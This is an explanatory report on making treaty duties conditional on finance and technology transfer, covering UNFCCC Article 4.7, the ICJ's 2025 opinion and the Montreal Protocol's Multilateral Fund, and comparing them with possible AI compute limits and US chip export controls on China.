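# Conditioning commitments on finance and technology transfer: from Article 4.7 of the UN climate convention to AI chip access

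## What does it mean to make a treaty commitment depend on help from others?

A conditional commitment is a promise that a party must keep only if another party does something else first or at the same time. Environmental treaties have used such promises since about 1990, mostly to bring in poorer countries that had done little to cause a problem and had little money to spend on it. The best-known case is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which governments later made the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Developing countries accepted duties under it, developed countries promised them money and technology, and Article 4.7 links those duties to that help. A similar exchange could arise over artificial intelligence. China has less computing power for AI than the United States and might want something in return if other governments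 asked it to accept a limit.

### The climate convention and its country lists

Governments adopted the convention in New York in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* (Depledge, 2019) explains that the convention's drafters meant it as a framework and expected later agreements to strengthen it. Every party takes on the general duties in Article 4.1, which include compiling an inventory of national emissions, running programmes to cut emissions and adapt to a changing climate, and cooperating on technology. These duties are binding, but each country has considerable discretion in carrying them out because it may take its own priorities and circumstances into account.

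Further duties depend on two lists at the end of the treaty. Annex I names the countries that in 1992 either belonged to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, or were moving from communism to a market economy. These countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Annex II names only the OECD members, 24 parties by 2019, which must also fund and assist action in developing countries. Negotiators used OECD membership, rather than national income or emissions per head, largely because it was simple and avoided an argument over who counted as developed.

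China is on neither list in the United Nations (1992) text, so it took on the general duties but no emission target, had no obligation to provide funding, and could receive support. The convention does not define "developing country". Depledge notes that in practice the term covers every party outside Annex I, although the UNFCCC secretariat's *Parties & Observers* page describes that group only as "mostly developing countries". A country is not reclassified automatically as it grows richer or emits more. The treaty's review of the lists allowed changes only if the country concerned approved, and China has kept its 1992 status while becoming the world's largest emitter.

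Turkey's long dispute over its listing suggests how much money was at stake. As an OECD member, it was listed in both Annex I and Annex II, and it refused to join the convention on those terms. The parties agreed in 2001 to remove it from Annex II, and Turkey then joined. But it was still in Annex I, which made it ineligible for climate finance. In 2018 it asked to be removed from that list too, but did not succeed.

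How much Annex II countries must pay depends on the task. For the reports that developing countries owe under the treaty, Article 4.3 sets the payment at the "agreed full costs". For everything else in Article 4.1, it is the "agreed full incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of the cleaner option over what a country would have spent anyway. Suppose a coal plant costs $100 million and a wind farm with the same output costs $130 million. The incremental cost is $30 million, and the country pays the other $100 million itself, since it needed the electricity anyway. Developing countries wanted the word "full", while donors wanted "agreed" because they feared an open-ended obligation. The treaty uses both words, so the body that runs the fund has to approve a project before the whole extra cost becomes payable.

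The duty on technology is looser. Article 4.5 commits Annex II countries to "take all practicable steps" to promote, facilitate and finance technology transfer, which is the movement of equipment, know-how or both from one country to another. *Methodological and Technological Issues in Technology Transfer*, a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change, treats the whole arrangement as a trade in which developing countries undertake the general duties "in return for assistance with finance and technology transfer".

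### Four ways of tying a duty to help

Treaty-makers have tried several designs for such a trade, and four of them matter here.

The loosest form of conditional commitment is a clause that makes performance depend on support. Article 4.7 is the standard example. It says that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" how far developed countries deliver finance and technology. The convention's reporting rules contain a narrower version. A country outside Annex I must submit its first report within three years, but that period may start when money becomes available.

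Another design is a fund that pays the incremental cost of complying. The Multilateral Fund, which governments set up in 1990 under the Montreal Protocol, pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Buyers can also pay per unit of result. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that it kept out of the air. Rich countries could buy these credits and count them towards their own targets.

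A government can split its pledge into an unconditional and a conditional part. In 2016, Indonesia pledged under the Paris Agreement to keep its 2030 emissions 29 per cent below the projected level through its own efforts, and up to 41 per cent below with international support.

| Kind of link | What the giver must do | What the receiver must do | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause on performance | Supply money and technology, in amounts the clause leaves open | Carry out its duties as far as support allows | The giver, on the receiver's reading |
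| Fund for incremental cost | Pay into a common fund and agree rules for spending it | Propose projects, show the extra cost, then make the change | The giver |
| Payment per unit of result | Buy units once an inspector has confirmed them | Invest, run the project and measure the outcome | The receiver |
| Split national pledge | Decide whether to pay for the conditional part | Deliver the unconditional part in any case | The receiver on the unconditional part, the giver on the rest |

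The order in which the sides act matters because whoever goes first risks the other side doing nothing. With a conditional clause alone, both sides can hold back and blame each other, and Article 4.7 does not specify a sum that would settle the argument. A fund puts the risk on donors, who protect themselves by approving projects one at a time. Payment for results moves the risk to the recipient and its investors, who may build a plant and then find that the price of credits has collapsed.

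Buyers of results worry instead about the baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the project. Nobody can observe this figure, and a seller who sets it too high gets paid for emission cuts that never happened.

The split pledge is the weakest of the four as a bargain because it amounts to a public offer that obliges no one to pay. It also gives a government that hopes for help a reason to keep its unconditional promise small.

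### Chips, memory and the machines that make them

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from data centres where thousands of specialised chips work together. The American company Nvidia designs the best known of these chips. Training a model consists largely of simple calculations, and an advanced AI chip performs enormous numbers of them at once.

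An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as a processor. Manufacturers make this fast memory by stacking memory chips and mounting the stack close to the processor. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so an otherwise good AI chip loses much of its value without enough HBM. Chinese chipmakers are short of HBM.

Chipmaking tools are the machines and design software manufacturers need to produce advanced chips. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, are the hardest to replace. Asking for tools is quite different from asking for chips, because a shipment of chips is out of date within a few years, while a country with the tools and people who know how to use them can keep making new ones.

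If governments wanted to limit AI by treaty, chips would be the easiest part to count. Algorithms are ideas, and trained models are files that whoever holds them can copy, but chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. The largest training runs also need so many chips that the buildings and power supply are hard to hide. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys ways to check a limit for general readers, including some that rely on what one country can find out by itself and others that need both countries to cooperate.

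A compute limit, meaning an agreed ceiling on AI compute, is the easiest option but still a difficult one. It could apply to the chips a country owns, the size of a single training run or the use of data centres. A count of chips in China would miss smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both have been a problem for Washington, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Developers also keep getting more out of the same hardware, so AI could keep improving even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

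### How American export controls restrict China's access

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The current American controls on AI chips date from October 2022, when the US government began requiring licenses to sell advanced chips anywhere in China. The aim, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, was to restrict China's ability both to buy high-end chips and to make them. The controls therefore cover chipmaking tools as well as chips. A year later the government widened the rules to close loopholes.

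In December 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added certain kinds of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls. It also clarified how the rules apply to software keys, the codes that unlock design and manufacturing programs. Some of the new provisions apply to goods that companies make outside the United States, because a ban on American exports alone would leave China free to buy elsewhere.

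The US has since relaxed the rules for some chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case, rather than presuming they should be refused. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

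The latest changes concern chips outside China. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate. On 16 November, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule against using overseas data centres to get round the controls. The Korea Times reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for licences for advanced chips, and that the restrictions exempt systems that serve online shops and social media.

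### If China were asked to limit its compute

As of 5 December 2026, no international limit on AI compute is in force, though the United States and China have made other agreements on AI. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and, by Bessent's account, on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government announced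 a limit on chips, training runs or data centres.

The United Nations has no such ceiling either. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement between countries. Prominent supporters of a limit have included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called in September 2026 for developers to slow down until safety work could catch up. Trump rejected the idea within days, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). Amodei conceded that the two countries might never achieve a limit that each could verify.

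Negotiations over limiting China's compute have not begun. If other governments asked China to accept limits while it was behind, it would have an obvious reason to ask for access to technology in return, as developing countries did over climate, because a freeze at present levels would also preserve the American lead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They recommend that the United States be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The side that is ahead could instead follow the example of the climate convention and offer advanced chips, chipmaking tools or shared models as part of the deal. China does object to American controls on this technology. At the first government talks on AI between the two countries, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese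 officials protested against American "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, but that protest did not set out what China would want in return for limiting its compute.

The comparison with climate also fits poorly in two ways. First, developing countries in 1992 wanted help with things they could not afford, whereas Chinese companies can pay for chips but are blocked by an American ban. Second, a wind farm that a donor helps to pay for lowers the emissions that the climate treaty is meant to reduce, while every AI chip sold to China would add to the total computing power that a compute limit was supposed to hold down.

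## Does Article 4.7 of the climate convention excuse a country that receives no help?

Article 4.7 probably does not release a country that receives no help from its duties, although it helps the country argue that others should expect less of it. China's *Written Statement* (2024) to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, goes further, arguing that the ambition of developing countries' action depends on whether developed countries meet their obligations to support them. In its July 2025 opinion on states' climate duties, the Court held that the duties in Article 4.1 bind all parties, and it mentioned Article 4.7 only in passing.

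### The wording of the clause

Article 4.7 is a single sentence in two halves. Its subject is "the extent to which developing country Parties will effectively implement" their commitments, meaning how much they do and how well. This covers all their commitments under the convention, including reporting and programmes to cut emissions.

Under Article 4.7, the extent to which developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" finance and technology from developed countries as a group, but the article sets no threshold. It also does not settle whether a country is excused if it receives all the money it applied for in a year when donors as a whole fell short, or if it receives nothing in a year when they paid generously.

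Under the second half of Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments must "take fully into account" that development and the eradication of poverty are their "first and overriding priorities". A developing country could rely on these words even if donors had paid in full. In its statement, China treats them as a separate limit, under which cuts in emissions should not outweigh a country's need to grow and reduce poverty. But a duty to take these priorities into account is weaker than a duty to give way to them. Article 4.1 already lets every party consider its own development priorities, yet still requires every party to act.

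The Convention on Biological Diversity, also adopted in May 1992, has an almost identical sentence in Article 20(4). The main difference is that its second half refers to "the fact that" development and poverty eradication come first. The ozone treaty had a similar clause two years earlier, with a procedure for countries that could not comply. Neither 1992 convention copied that procedure.

### From Beijing to Paris

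In June 1991 ministers from 41 developing countries met in Beijing and adopted a declaration on environment and development. They held developed countries mainly responsible for damage to the global environment and asked for new and additional money and for clean technology on preferential terms. They also opposed environmental conditions on aid. In the climate talks, the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations, worked with China for a treaty that would link developing countries' duties to such help.

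More than 140 states negotiated the convention in less than seventeen months, according to the United Nations history of the convention. Resources' *Evolution and Key Provisions of the FCCC* says the administration of President George H. W. Bush accepted the result "somewhat reluctantly".

American negotiators were especially wary of Article 3, which sets out the convention's principles. One of these is "common but differentiated responsibilities", the idea that all countries share the problem but do not owe the same effort. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026), drawing on Daniel Bodansky's 1993 commentary on the convention, explains that the United States sought amendments to make the principles a guide rather than a source of duties, to replace prescriptive wording with discretionary wording, and to confine the principles to this treaty so that they could not grow into general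 international law. One result of this effort is a footnote stating that the article titles are there only to help the reader.

Article 4.7 looks like a compromise of the same kind. Developing countries got a sentence linking their performance to support, while donors kept any sum, deadline or penalty out of it. Each side could describe the sentence in its own way.

Later decisions did little to settle the matter. In 2001 the parties adopted a decision on capacity building (help with training and institutions), available from the research institute IIED, and named Article 4.7 among the provisions that guided them. This shows that governments regarded the clause as a reason to provide help, but the decision's opening does not excuse countries that receive none. China's statement relies instead on the Cancún Agreements of 2010, in which governments recognised that developing countries "could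 enhance their mitigation actions" (cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air) depending on support. That wording concerns action beyond what a country already does. Rajamani adds that the Mexican chair drafted the final Cancún text and presented it in the last hours on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, so its phrases are weak evidence of a common understanding.

The Paris Agreement offers better evidence, because governments considered a sentence much like Article 4.7 while negotiating it. Under one option in the UNFCCC's *Draft Agreement 9 Dec 2015* (2015), the efforts of developing countries "will depend on the extent of support they receive". Three days later, governments adopted different wording. Article 4.5 of the treaty requires support for developing countries and recognises that more support "will allow for higher ambition". Under this wording, a shortage of support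 does not cancel the basic duty.

The change matters because the main duty on emissions today comes from the Paris Agreement. Each party must prepare a national pledge, submit a new one every five years and take measures at home to achieve it. The text of Article 4.7 refers to commitments "under the Convention". China argues that the Paris Agreement must be read in line with the Convention, and the Court also saw no conflict between the two. Even so, it would be odd to read into the Paris Agreement a condition that its negotiators considered and left out.

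### Firm duties and soft ones

Whether a country needs an excuse depends on how strict its duties are. The fullest guide to those duties is the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). Such opinions do not bind governments, but they can be persuasive and serve as evidence of what international law requires (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

The Court distinguished between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. A state breaches an obligation of result if it fails to achieve the result. An obligation of conduct requires a state to use all the means at its disposal, and a state that does so commits no breach even if it falls short. Lawyers call this standard of care due diligence. The Court added that the line between the two kinds of obligation is not always sharp.

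| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4.1(a) and (j) | All parties | Compile emission inventories and report on implementation | Firm, an obligation of result |
| Article 4.1(b) | All parties | Draw up, publish and carry out a programme on emissions and adaptation | Firm on drawing up and publishing it; carrying it out looks more like an obligation of conduct |
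| Article 4.1(c) | All parties | Cooperate on developing and spreading clean technology | Softer, an obligation of conduct |
| Article 4.3, on reports | Annex II countries | Pay the "agreed full costs" | Binding, once the two sides agree on the cost |
| Article 4.3, on measures | Annex II countries | Pay the "agreed full incremental costs" | Binding, but only for measures agreed with the body that runs the fund |
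| Article 4.5 | Annex II countries | Take "all practicable steps" on technology | The softest of these duties |

The entry on carrying out a programme is partly an inference. The Court listed drawing up and publishing national programmes among the obligations of result, but did not list implementing them. It also warned that adopting a policy "as a mere formality" would not satisfy an obligation of result, so a country cannot meet the obligation by publishing an empty document.

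The duty to pay in Article 4.3 is strongly worded but sets no amounts. It requires "new and additional" money, which should rule out relabelling existing development aid, but it does not define the level of aid above which money counts as additional. It also calls for adequate and predictable funding and for burden sharing among donors, without giving a total or any country's share.

The treaty requires less on technology than on finance. The phrases "all practicable steps" and "as appropriate" in Article 4.5 leave a lot to the donor's judgement. Private companies own much of the technology, so a government can more easily subsidise a licence or pay for training than order a transfer. The article also allows for "access to" technology instead of its transfer, and a donor could argue that a sale at the market price provides access.

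### What the Court made of finance and of Article 4.7

The Court treated the duties on finance and technology in Articles 4.3 to 4.5 as part of a wider duty to cooperate, which it classed as an obligation of conduct. Deciding whether a donor has done enough means asking, case by case, whether it acted in good faith, taking account of what the parties have agreed at their annual conferences.

The Court was somewhat more demanding about the Paris Agreement. Article 9 obliges developed countries to provide money, and the Court called this legally binding although the article names no amount. In its view, they must pay at a level that allows the world to meet the agreement's goals, including the limit on warming. That level is judged by what developed countries can afford and what developing countries need.

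This helps developing countries politically, because a donor can no longer easily call climate finance charity. It helps them less in a legal argument over Article 4.7. If the donor's duty is one of effort, a shortfall in funding does not by itself prove a breach. The developing country would first have to show that donors could reasonably have done more.

China's statement suggests how such a case would begin. It cites the charity Oxfam's estimate that developed countries' climate support in 2020 was really worth only about $21 billion to $24.5 billion. Those countries had promised in 2009 to raise $100 billion a year by 2020. India also raised the unmet promise at the hearings in December 2024, according to Global Issues' *Climate Finance Not Charity, But Obligation, International Court of Justice hears* (2024). But the $100 billion figure comes from a later political pledge, and Article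 4.3 contains no number. Missing the pledge is good evidence that the support was inadequate, though it does not automatically breach the treaty.

In its chapter on the climate treaties, the Court mentioned Article 4.7 once, in a list of provisions that put the duty to cooperate into practice, but did not interpret it. It also did not discuss Article 20(4) in its passage on the biodiversity convention. These omissions are limited evidence of its view, since the Court said that it did not have to address every obligation in the treaties. Still, it held that Article 4.1 creates binding duties for all parties without adding a caveat about support, although that was an obvious place for one.

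The Court said more about poverty when it discussed customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Under these rules a state must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) describes this as a flexible standard that depends on a state's circumstances, including its resources. A state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it may therefore not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. But the Court held that limited means "cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption", and that even a state with few resources must do what it can.

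This customary duty exists alongside the treaties, so even if Article 4.7 did suspend a country's commitments under the convention, the country would still have to use the means it had to prevent harm to the climate.

According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), China's foreign ministry welcomed the opinion and stressed that developed countries should take the lead. But the Court also said that a country's status as developed or developing is not fixed, and that states must do more as their economies grow. A country that has become much richer since 1992, such as China, will find it harder to blame its inaction on a lack of aid.

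### A condition, a fact or a lever?

China comes closest to reading the clause as a legal condition. It says in its statement that developing countries have limited duties on emissions "under certain conditions", and cites Article 4.7 for the first condition. It also applies the clause to reporting. On adaptation to climate change, it argues that nobody can judge whether a developing country has met its duties without considering the support it received. But China accepts that every party to the Paris Agreement must prepare a pledge and pursue measures at home. It wants a lower standard for countries that get no help, rather than a full exemption.

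The words "will depend on" give this reading some support, and the opinion incidentally strengthens it. Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement says that each new pledge "will" go further than the last. Some governments told the Court that this was only encouragement, since treaties normally impose duties with the word "shall". The Court disagreed and read "will" as prescriptive in that context. A lawyer for a developing country could argue that "will depend on" should be read the same way.

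The rest of the treaty is harder to reconcile with reading Article 4.7 as a condition. The drafters wrote an explicit condition elsewhere, in the rule that lets a first report wait for money, which identifies both a duty and the event that triggers it. Article 4.7 has no comparable trigger, and the word "extent" suggests a matter of degree rather than a full suspension of the duty.

A second view is that Article 4.7 states a fact: poor countries without money and equipment will manage less. This reading fits the words "extent" and "effectively", and it explains why the clause does not contradict Article 4.1. A statement of fact can still have the legal effect expected of a sentence in a treaty, although defenders of the condition reading might object that governments do not spend months negotiating a prediction. Because of this clause, anyone judging a country's efforts should ask what help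 the country had. That question matters a great deal when the duty is to use all available means, but much less when the duty is to submit a report.

The second half of the clause fits the factual view less neatly, because words about taking priorities "fully into account" sound like an instruction. Even read that way, they tell countries to weigh development and poverty when deciding how much a country should do, which falls far short of permission to do nothing.

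Whatever the clause's legal effect, developing countries also use it politically, to shift discussion from their own performance to that of donors. The South Centre (2013), a research body set up by developing countries, examined developed countries' compliance with their duties, with separate parts on finance and technology. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN made a related argument in the General Assembly when it explained that it could not vote for a climate resolution that left out "means of implementation", the usual UN term for finance, technology and capacity building. Countries can apply this kind of pressure without going to court, and it works best when the legal position is vague.

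The factual reading fits the treaty better than the other legal readings. It gives every word a meaning and leaves the binding duties in Article 4.1 intact, and it still allows countries to use the clause as leverage. The question remains open because no court has interpreted the clause and China's reading has some basis in the text.

### Could a country suspend its duties because donors broke theirs?

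A country might rely on the general law of treaties instead of Article 4.7. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a sufficiently serious breach by one party can allow others to suspend a treaty. If the treaty has many parties, a country acting alone must usually show that the breach specially affected it, and it may then suspend the treaty only between itself and the state at fault. It must also notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months before suspending.

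These rules suit a trade agreement better than a climate treaty. A country can impose tariffs on one trading partner alone, but its emissions affect every country. If it abandons its climate programme because Germany has not paid, Fiji suffers too. The Court regarded states' duties to protect the climate as duties to the international community as a whole, which makes it even harder to treat them as one side of an exchange between two states.

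The state at fault would also be difficult to identify. Donors pay into common funds, and Article 4.3 does not assign them individual shares, so each can blame the others for a shortfall.

The Vienna Convention allows a treaty to have its own rule on breach. Supporters of the condition reading could argue that Article 4.7 is such a rule and that the ordinary requirements therefore do not apply. But one would then expect the climate convention to include a way to use the rule. A country has nowhere to file a claim under Article 4.7, and no body is assigned to decide whether support was inadequate or when the suspended duty should resume. Article 13 required the parties to consider a process for resolving questions about implementation. They negotiated most of the details in the 1990s but never put it into effect. A dispute can go to the ICJ only if the countries on both sides have accepted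 its jurisdiction.

In practice, a country would have to judge its own case. Donors could reject its judgement, and nobody would be required to settle the dispute.

### A country that receives half the money

Suppose a developing country and the fund agree that the country's next report will cost $1 million. They also agree on a mitigation programme to replace 40 coal-fired heating plants, at an extra cost of $40 million. Donors then provide half of each sum.

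If Article 4.7 is a strict legal condition, the country could put off both the report and the programme until the rest arrives. The word "extent" fits better with a proportional version, in which the country replaces 20 plants and submits a less complete report, perhaps one that counts emissions from energy but not from farming. This works reasonably well for heating plants but badly for a report, because other governments can't work out the country's total emissions from a partial inventory.

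On the factual reading, the country must submit the whole report, because reporting is an obligation of result. It could delay only if this were its first report and the deadline had not yet started to run. It must also draw up and publish the full programme. It should then replace the 20 plants that the money covers and as many of the others as it can afford. A very poor country with no money to spare might lawfully leave the other 20 in operation. A richer country that could pay to replace them itself would have a much weaker excuse, even though donors had fallen short by the same amount.

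If the clause only gives the country political leverage, it does not excuse the country from any of its duties. The country can complain at the next climate conference, refuse to discuss new duties and make more of its next pledge conditional on support. Its freedom over that pledge is limited, because the Court held that each pledge under the Paris Agreement must reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". But the Court also accepted that this standard varies with a country's level of development and national circumstances.

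On every reading, the donors still owe the missing $20.5 million. Their position under Article 4.3 is weakest here, because they cannot dispute costs that both sides have already agreed on. The developing country can demand payment without proving that its own duties have lapsed.

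## How did the ozone treaty make payment for compliance work?

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer made payment for compliance work mainly because donors backed the promise with substantial funding and released it as countries cut their use of ozone-depleting substances. The treaty has a clause much like Article 4.7 of the climate convention, along with a procedure for using it. The problem was also unusually easy to solve with money, but the arrangement still missed illegal production in China after 2012.

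### What China and India held out for

The ozone layer absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, break it down, as do halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited five CFCs and three halons. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could comply ten years later than other countries. But many of them saw the treaty's language on subsidies and technical help as little more than a promise, according to Pfluger (2010) in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*.

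China and India refused to join the protocol. They then used only a small fraction of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, but they had over a third of its people and fast-growing demand. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the protocol's limits. Rich countries therefore had a strong reason to reopen the terms.

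China and India wanted industrialised nations to pay all their incremental costs. At a 1989 conference in London, China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund financed entirely by rich countries and asked for the more expensive substitutes "free of charge". India cared more about who would own the technology. Some of the chemicals replacing CFCs would themselves be phased out within decades, and Indian officials feared depending on foreign manufacturers for products that India could not make. They wanted the technology transferred outright, which many manufacturers resisted because they held the patents.

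Governments settled the matter in London between 27 and 29 June 1990. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists China and India among the non-party states that attended. After the meeting adopted the amended text, India's representative said that the original had discriminated against developing countries, that the new version met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend that her government sign it. China's representative said he would recommend ratification. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

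Pfluger argues that the money and technology on offer were the main reason China and India joined. China's government saw a chance to keep its exporters competitive, and its environment agency stood to gain staff, training and authority from running the projects. India was more reluctant. Small and informal businesses made up two-thirds of its users of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the government did not know how to find them all. India joined largely because it saw no better way to get help and avoid trade sanctions.

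### If the money did not arrive

The London meeting rewrote Article 5, which covers developing countries. Under Article 5(5), both their capacity to comply and their compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial cooperation and technology transfer. The treaty also sets out what happens if that support falls short.

Under Article 5(6), a country that has taken "all practicable steps" but cannot meet its limits because support is inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat in writing at any time. The secretariat forwards the notice to the other parties, which consider it at their next meeting and decide on "appropriate action". Under Article 5(7), no one may invoke the non-compliance procedure against the country until that meeting, and the parties can extend this protection.

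That procedure lets one government report another's failure to comply. A committee of a few parties examines the case and reports to the full meeting, which can offer help or call for other steps. Governments adopted a first version in London. They agreed to enact the procedure in 1992, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

If the parties cannot reach consensus on a notice, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries covered by Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. This rule prevents donors from dismissing a complaint by themselves and recipients from voting themselves an exemption.

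This gives a country only a partial excuse. It must still make its cuts while the parties consider its notice, and it has to argue that it tried. But it has a forum for that argument, which Article 4.7 does not provide.

The timetable also kept the dispute from becoming urgent. In London, governments agreed to cut CFC use from its 1986 level by 50 per cent by 1995 and 85 per cent by 1997, and to end it by 2000. Developing countries had ten more years for each step, which moved their deadlines to 2005, 2007 and 2010. This gave donors more than a decade to pay before the first large cut was due. The parties also had to review the position of developing countries by 1995, including whether support had arrived, and could revise the schedule.

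India had cause to complain by then. *The phase continues* (1995), published in the Indian magazine Down To Earth that June, reported that the Fund had provided just over $10 million towards a phase-out it was expected to support with $2 billion. That gap could have become a reason for doing nothing if India's commitment had rested only on a clause like Article 4.7. The ozone treaty still gave India ten years before it had to halve its CFC use.

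### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

Article 10 requires the parties to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance through a financial mechanism that includes the Multilateral Fund. Contributions must be additional to other aid, and each donor's share follows the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. In the first three years, each country's share was capped at 25 per cent. The United States owed that maximum, which came to $13.3 million a year.

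The first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as further countries joined. Some donors also linked their own offers to membership. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher told the London meeting that Britain would give at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. China and India could therefore see how much money their joining would add.

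A fourteen-member executive committee runs the Fund, with seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest. It tries to reach consensus, and if it can't, it votes by the same double-majority rule as the full meeting. Under its original terms of reference, the committee had to approve any project with agreed incremental costs above $500,000. The World Bank and UN agencies helped countries prepare and carry out projects.

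Governments also agreed on an indicative list of costs, which includes converting a factory, closing one early, building a replacement of the same capacity, retraining workers and importing substitutes. The committee must check for double counting and take savings into account. A refrigerator maker that spent $1 million on new equipment and $200,000 on a licence, then saved $150,000 by wasting less material, would have an incremental cost of about $1.05 million. The Fund pays higher running costs only for a transition period.

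Article 10A, the clause on technology, requires each party to take "every practicable step" to see that the best available substitutes reach developing countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". This is barely firmer than the climate convention's wording, but the list of costs the Fund could cover includes patents, designs and royalties, so it could buy what governments could not order companies to hand over. India had asked for more. Tina Birmpili, the Fund's chief officer, said in 2025 that such transfers had helped companies in developing countries to expand and compete abroad (Hou, 2025, *Nation leads in reducing ozone-depleting substances*). She runs the Fund, so her assessment is hardly neutral, but it bears on India's worst fear, which was permanent dependence.

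At least one large donor told the London meeting that the programme should not be viewed as a precedent for other negotiations. Article 10 also leaves open future arrangements on other environmental issues.

### Paying China in instalments

At first the Fund paid for China's phase-out one company at a time. The World Bank (2014), which ran much of the work, found this slow and expensive. This approach also did not guarantee that the national total would fall, because one factory could expand while another converted.

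From 1997 the Bank and the Chinese government switched to sector plans, each covering a whole industry such as halon production or car air conditioning. Companies bid every year for phase-out contracts, which went to those offering the lowest cost per kilogram of chemicals eliminated. The Bank paid according to performance, and inspectors confirmed that firms had dismantled their old equipment.

The next round dealt with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced many CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. The Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* tied money closely to results. China would receive $270 million between 2011 and 2015 and reduce its HCFC use to 16,979 "ODP tonnes", a unit that weights each chemical by its capacity to deplete ozone. To obtain each instalment, China had to meet its national limits for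 all the relevant years, and an independent body normally had to verify this. Inspectors also had to check a random sample of at least 5 per cent of the production lines converted in a given year.

If China missed a target, it was not entitled to the next payment until it caught up. The committee could also deduct a set amount for every kilogram by which China fell short. The committee bore some risk too, because the schedule put $127 million, or 47 per cent of the total, in the first year. Factories need money to buy equipment before they can stop using the old chemicals. After the first instalment, the committee's leverage came from the remaining $143 million.

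| Programme in China | Funding | What China had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sector plans, mainly for CFCs and halons, 1997–2013 | $440 million | End more than 100,000 tonnes of production and 110,000 tonnes of use |
| HCFC use, first stage, 2011–2015 | $270 million | Bring use down to 16,979 ODP tonnes by 2015 |
| HCFC production, to 2030 | Up to $385 million | Close and dismantle lines that make HCFCs only for controlled uses |

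Factories may still make HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, so the last programme required China to ensure that plants which took the money did not switch to that business, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*.

These three programmes come to about $1.1 billion if the Fund pays the last one in full. Consistent with that total, the environmental news site Dialogue Earth estimates that Chinese enterprises have received more than $1 billion, over a third of the Fund's total. China closed its last six CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the treaty deadline.

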